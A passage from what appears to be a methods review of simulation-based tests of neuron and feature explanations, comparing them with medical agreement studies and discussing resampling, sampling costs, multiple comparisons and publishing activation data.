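Several of the medical items also apply well here. According to *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*, test sets can be biased if researchers select only high-quality cases, which resembles testing an explanation on a feature's most activating texts. In *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)*, Gerke, Möller and colleagues (2018) describe a student's project in which two raters assessed 2,625 stained spots on slices of artery. The spots came from five arteries in three patients, so the measurements were too closely related for ordinary limits of agreement. The 640 tokens in a standard simulation test similarly come from only ten texts, so researchers should calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole texts, although ten is very few.

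An updated medical guideline is in preparation, but it probably won't address simulators directly, because the plan for its literature review excludes data on the reliability of automated systems (Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues, 2026, *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*).

### What the extra measures cost

Most of the measures in the report on A, B and C take almost no compute, because a program can calculate them from the same pairs of predicted and real activations. Getting enough suitable text takes much more. If a feature is active on one token in 1,000, finding 30 active tokens takes about 30,000 random ones, 47 times as many as the standard test uses. Sampling more texts in which the feature is active, and weighting them correctly, would reduce the number of tokens needed.

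Human labels cost more. In an early version of their crowdsourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that labeling every image would cost $108,000, and that their sampling and rating methods cut this to $720. Because they chose the images to estimate correlation efficiently, the same sample would probably give noisier estimates of other measures, such as precision, which depends on images that contain the concept but don't activate the neuron.

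More measures also give authors more chances to emphasize a favorable result. If two methods are equally good, six independent tests at the 5% level have a 26% chance of producing at least one significant difference. The measures here are related, so the real figure would be lower, but the problem remains. The remedy is to name the main measure and any thresholds before seeing the scores. *Using multiple agreement methods for continuous repeated measures data* recommends the same for the largest acceptable difference between two medical devices. Chen marks every analysis chosen after seeing the data with a dagger, so readers can distinguish these analyses from the planned ones.

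Papers that choose different main measures will be harder to compare, so every paper could also report the ordinary correlation and describe its test texts. Publishing the predicted and real activations would help even more, because other researchers could then calculate any measure they needed. Storing 640 pairs of activations for each of the 458,752 neurons in Transluce's database would take about 1.2 gigabytes at two bytes per number.
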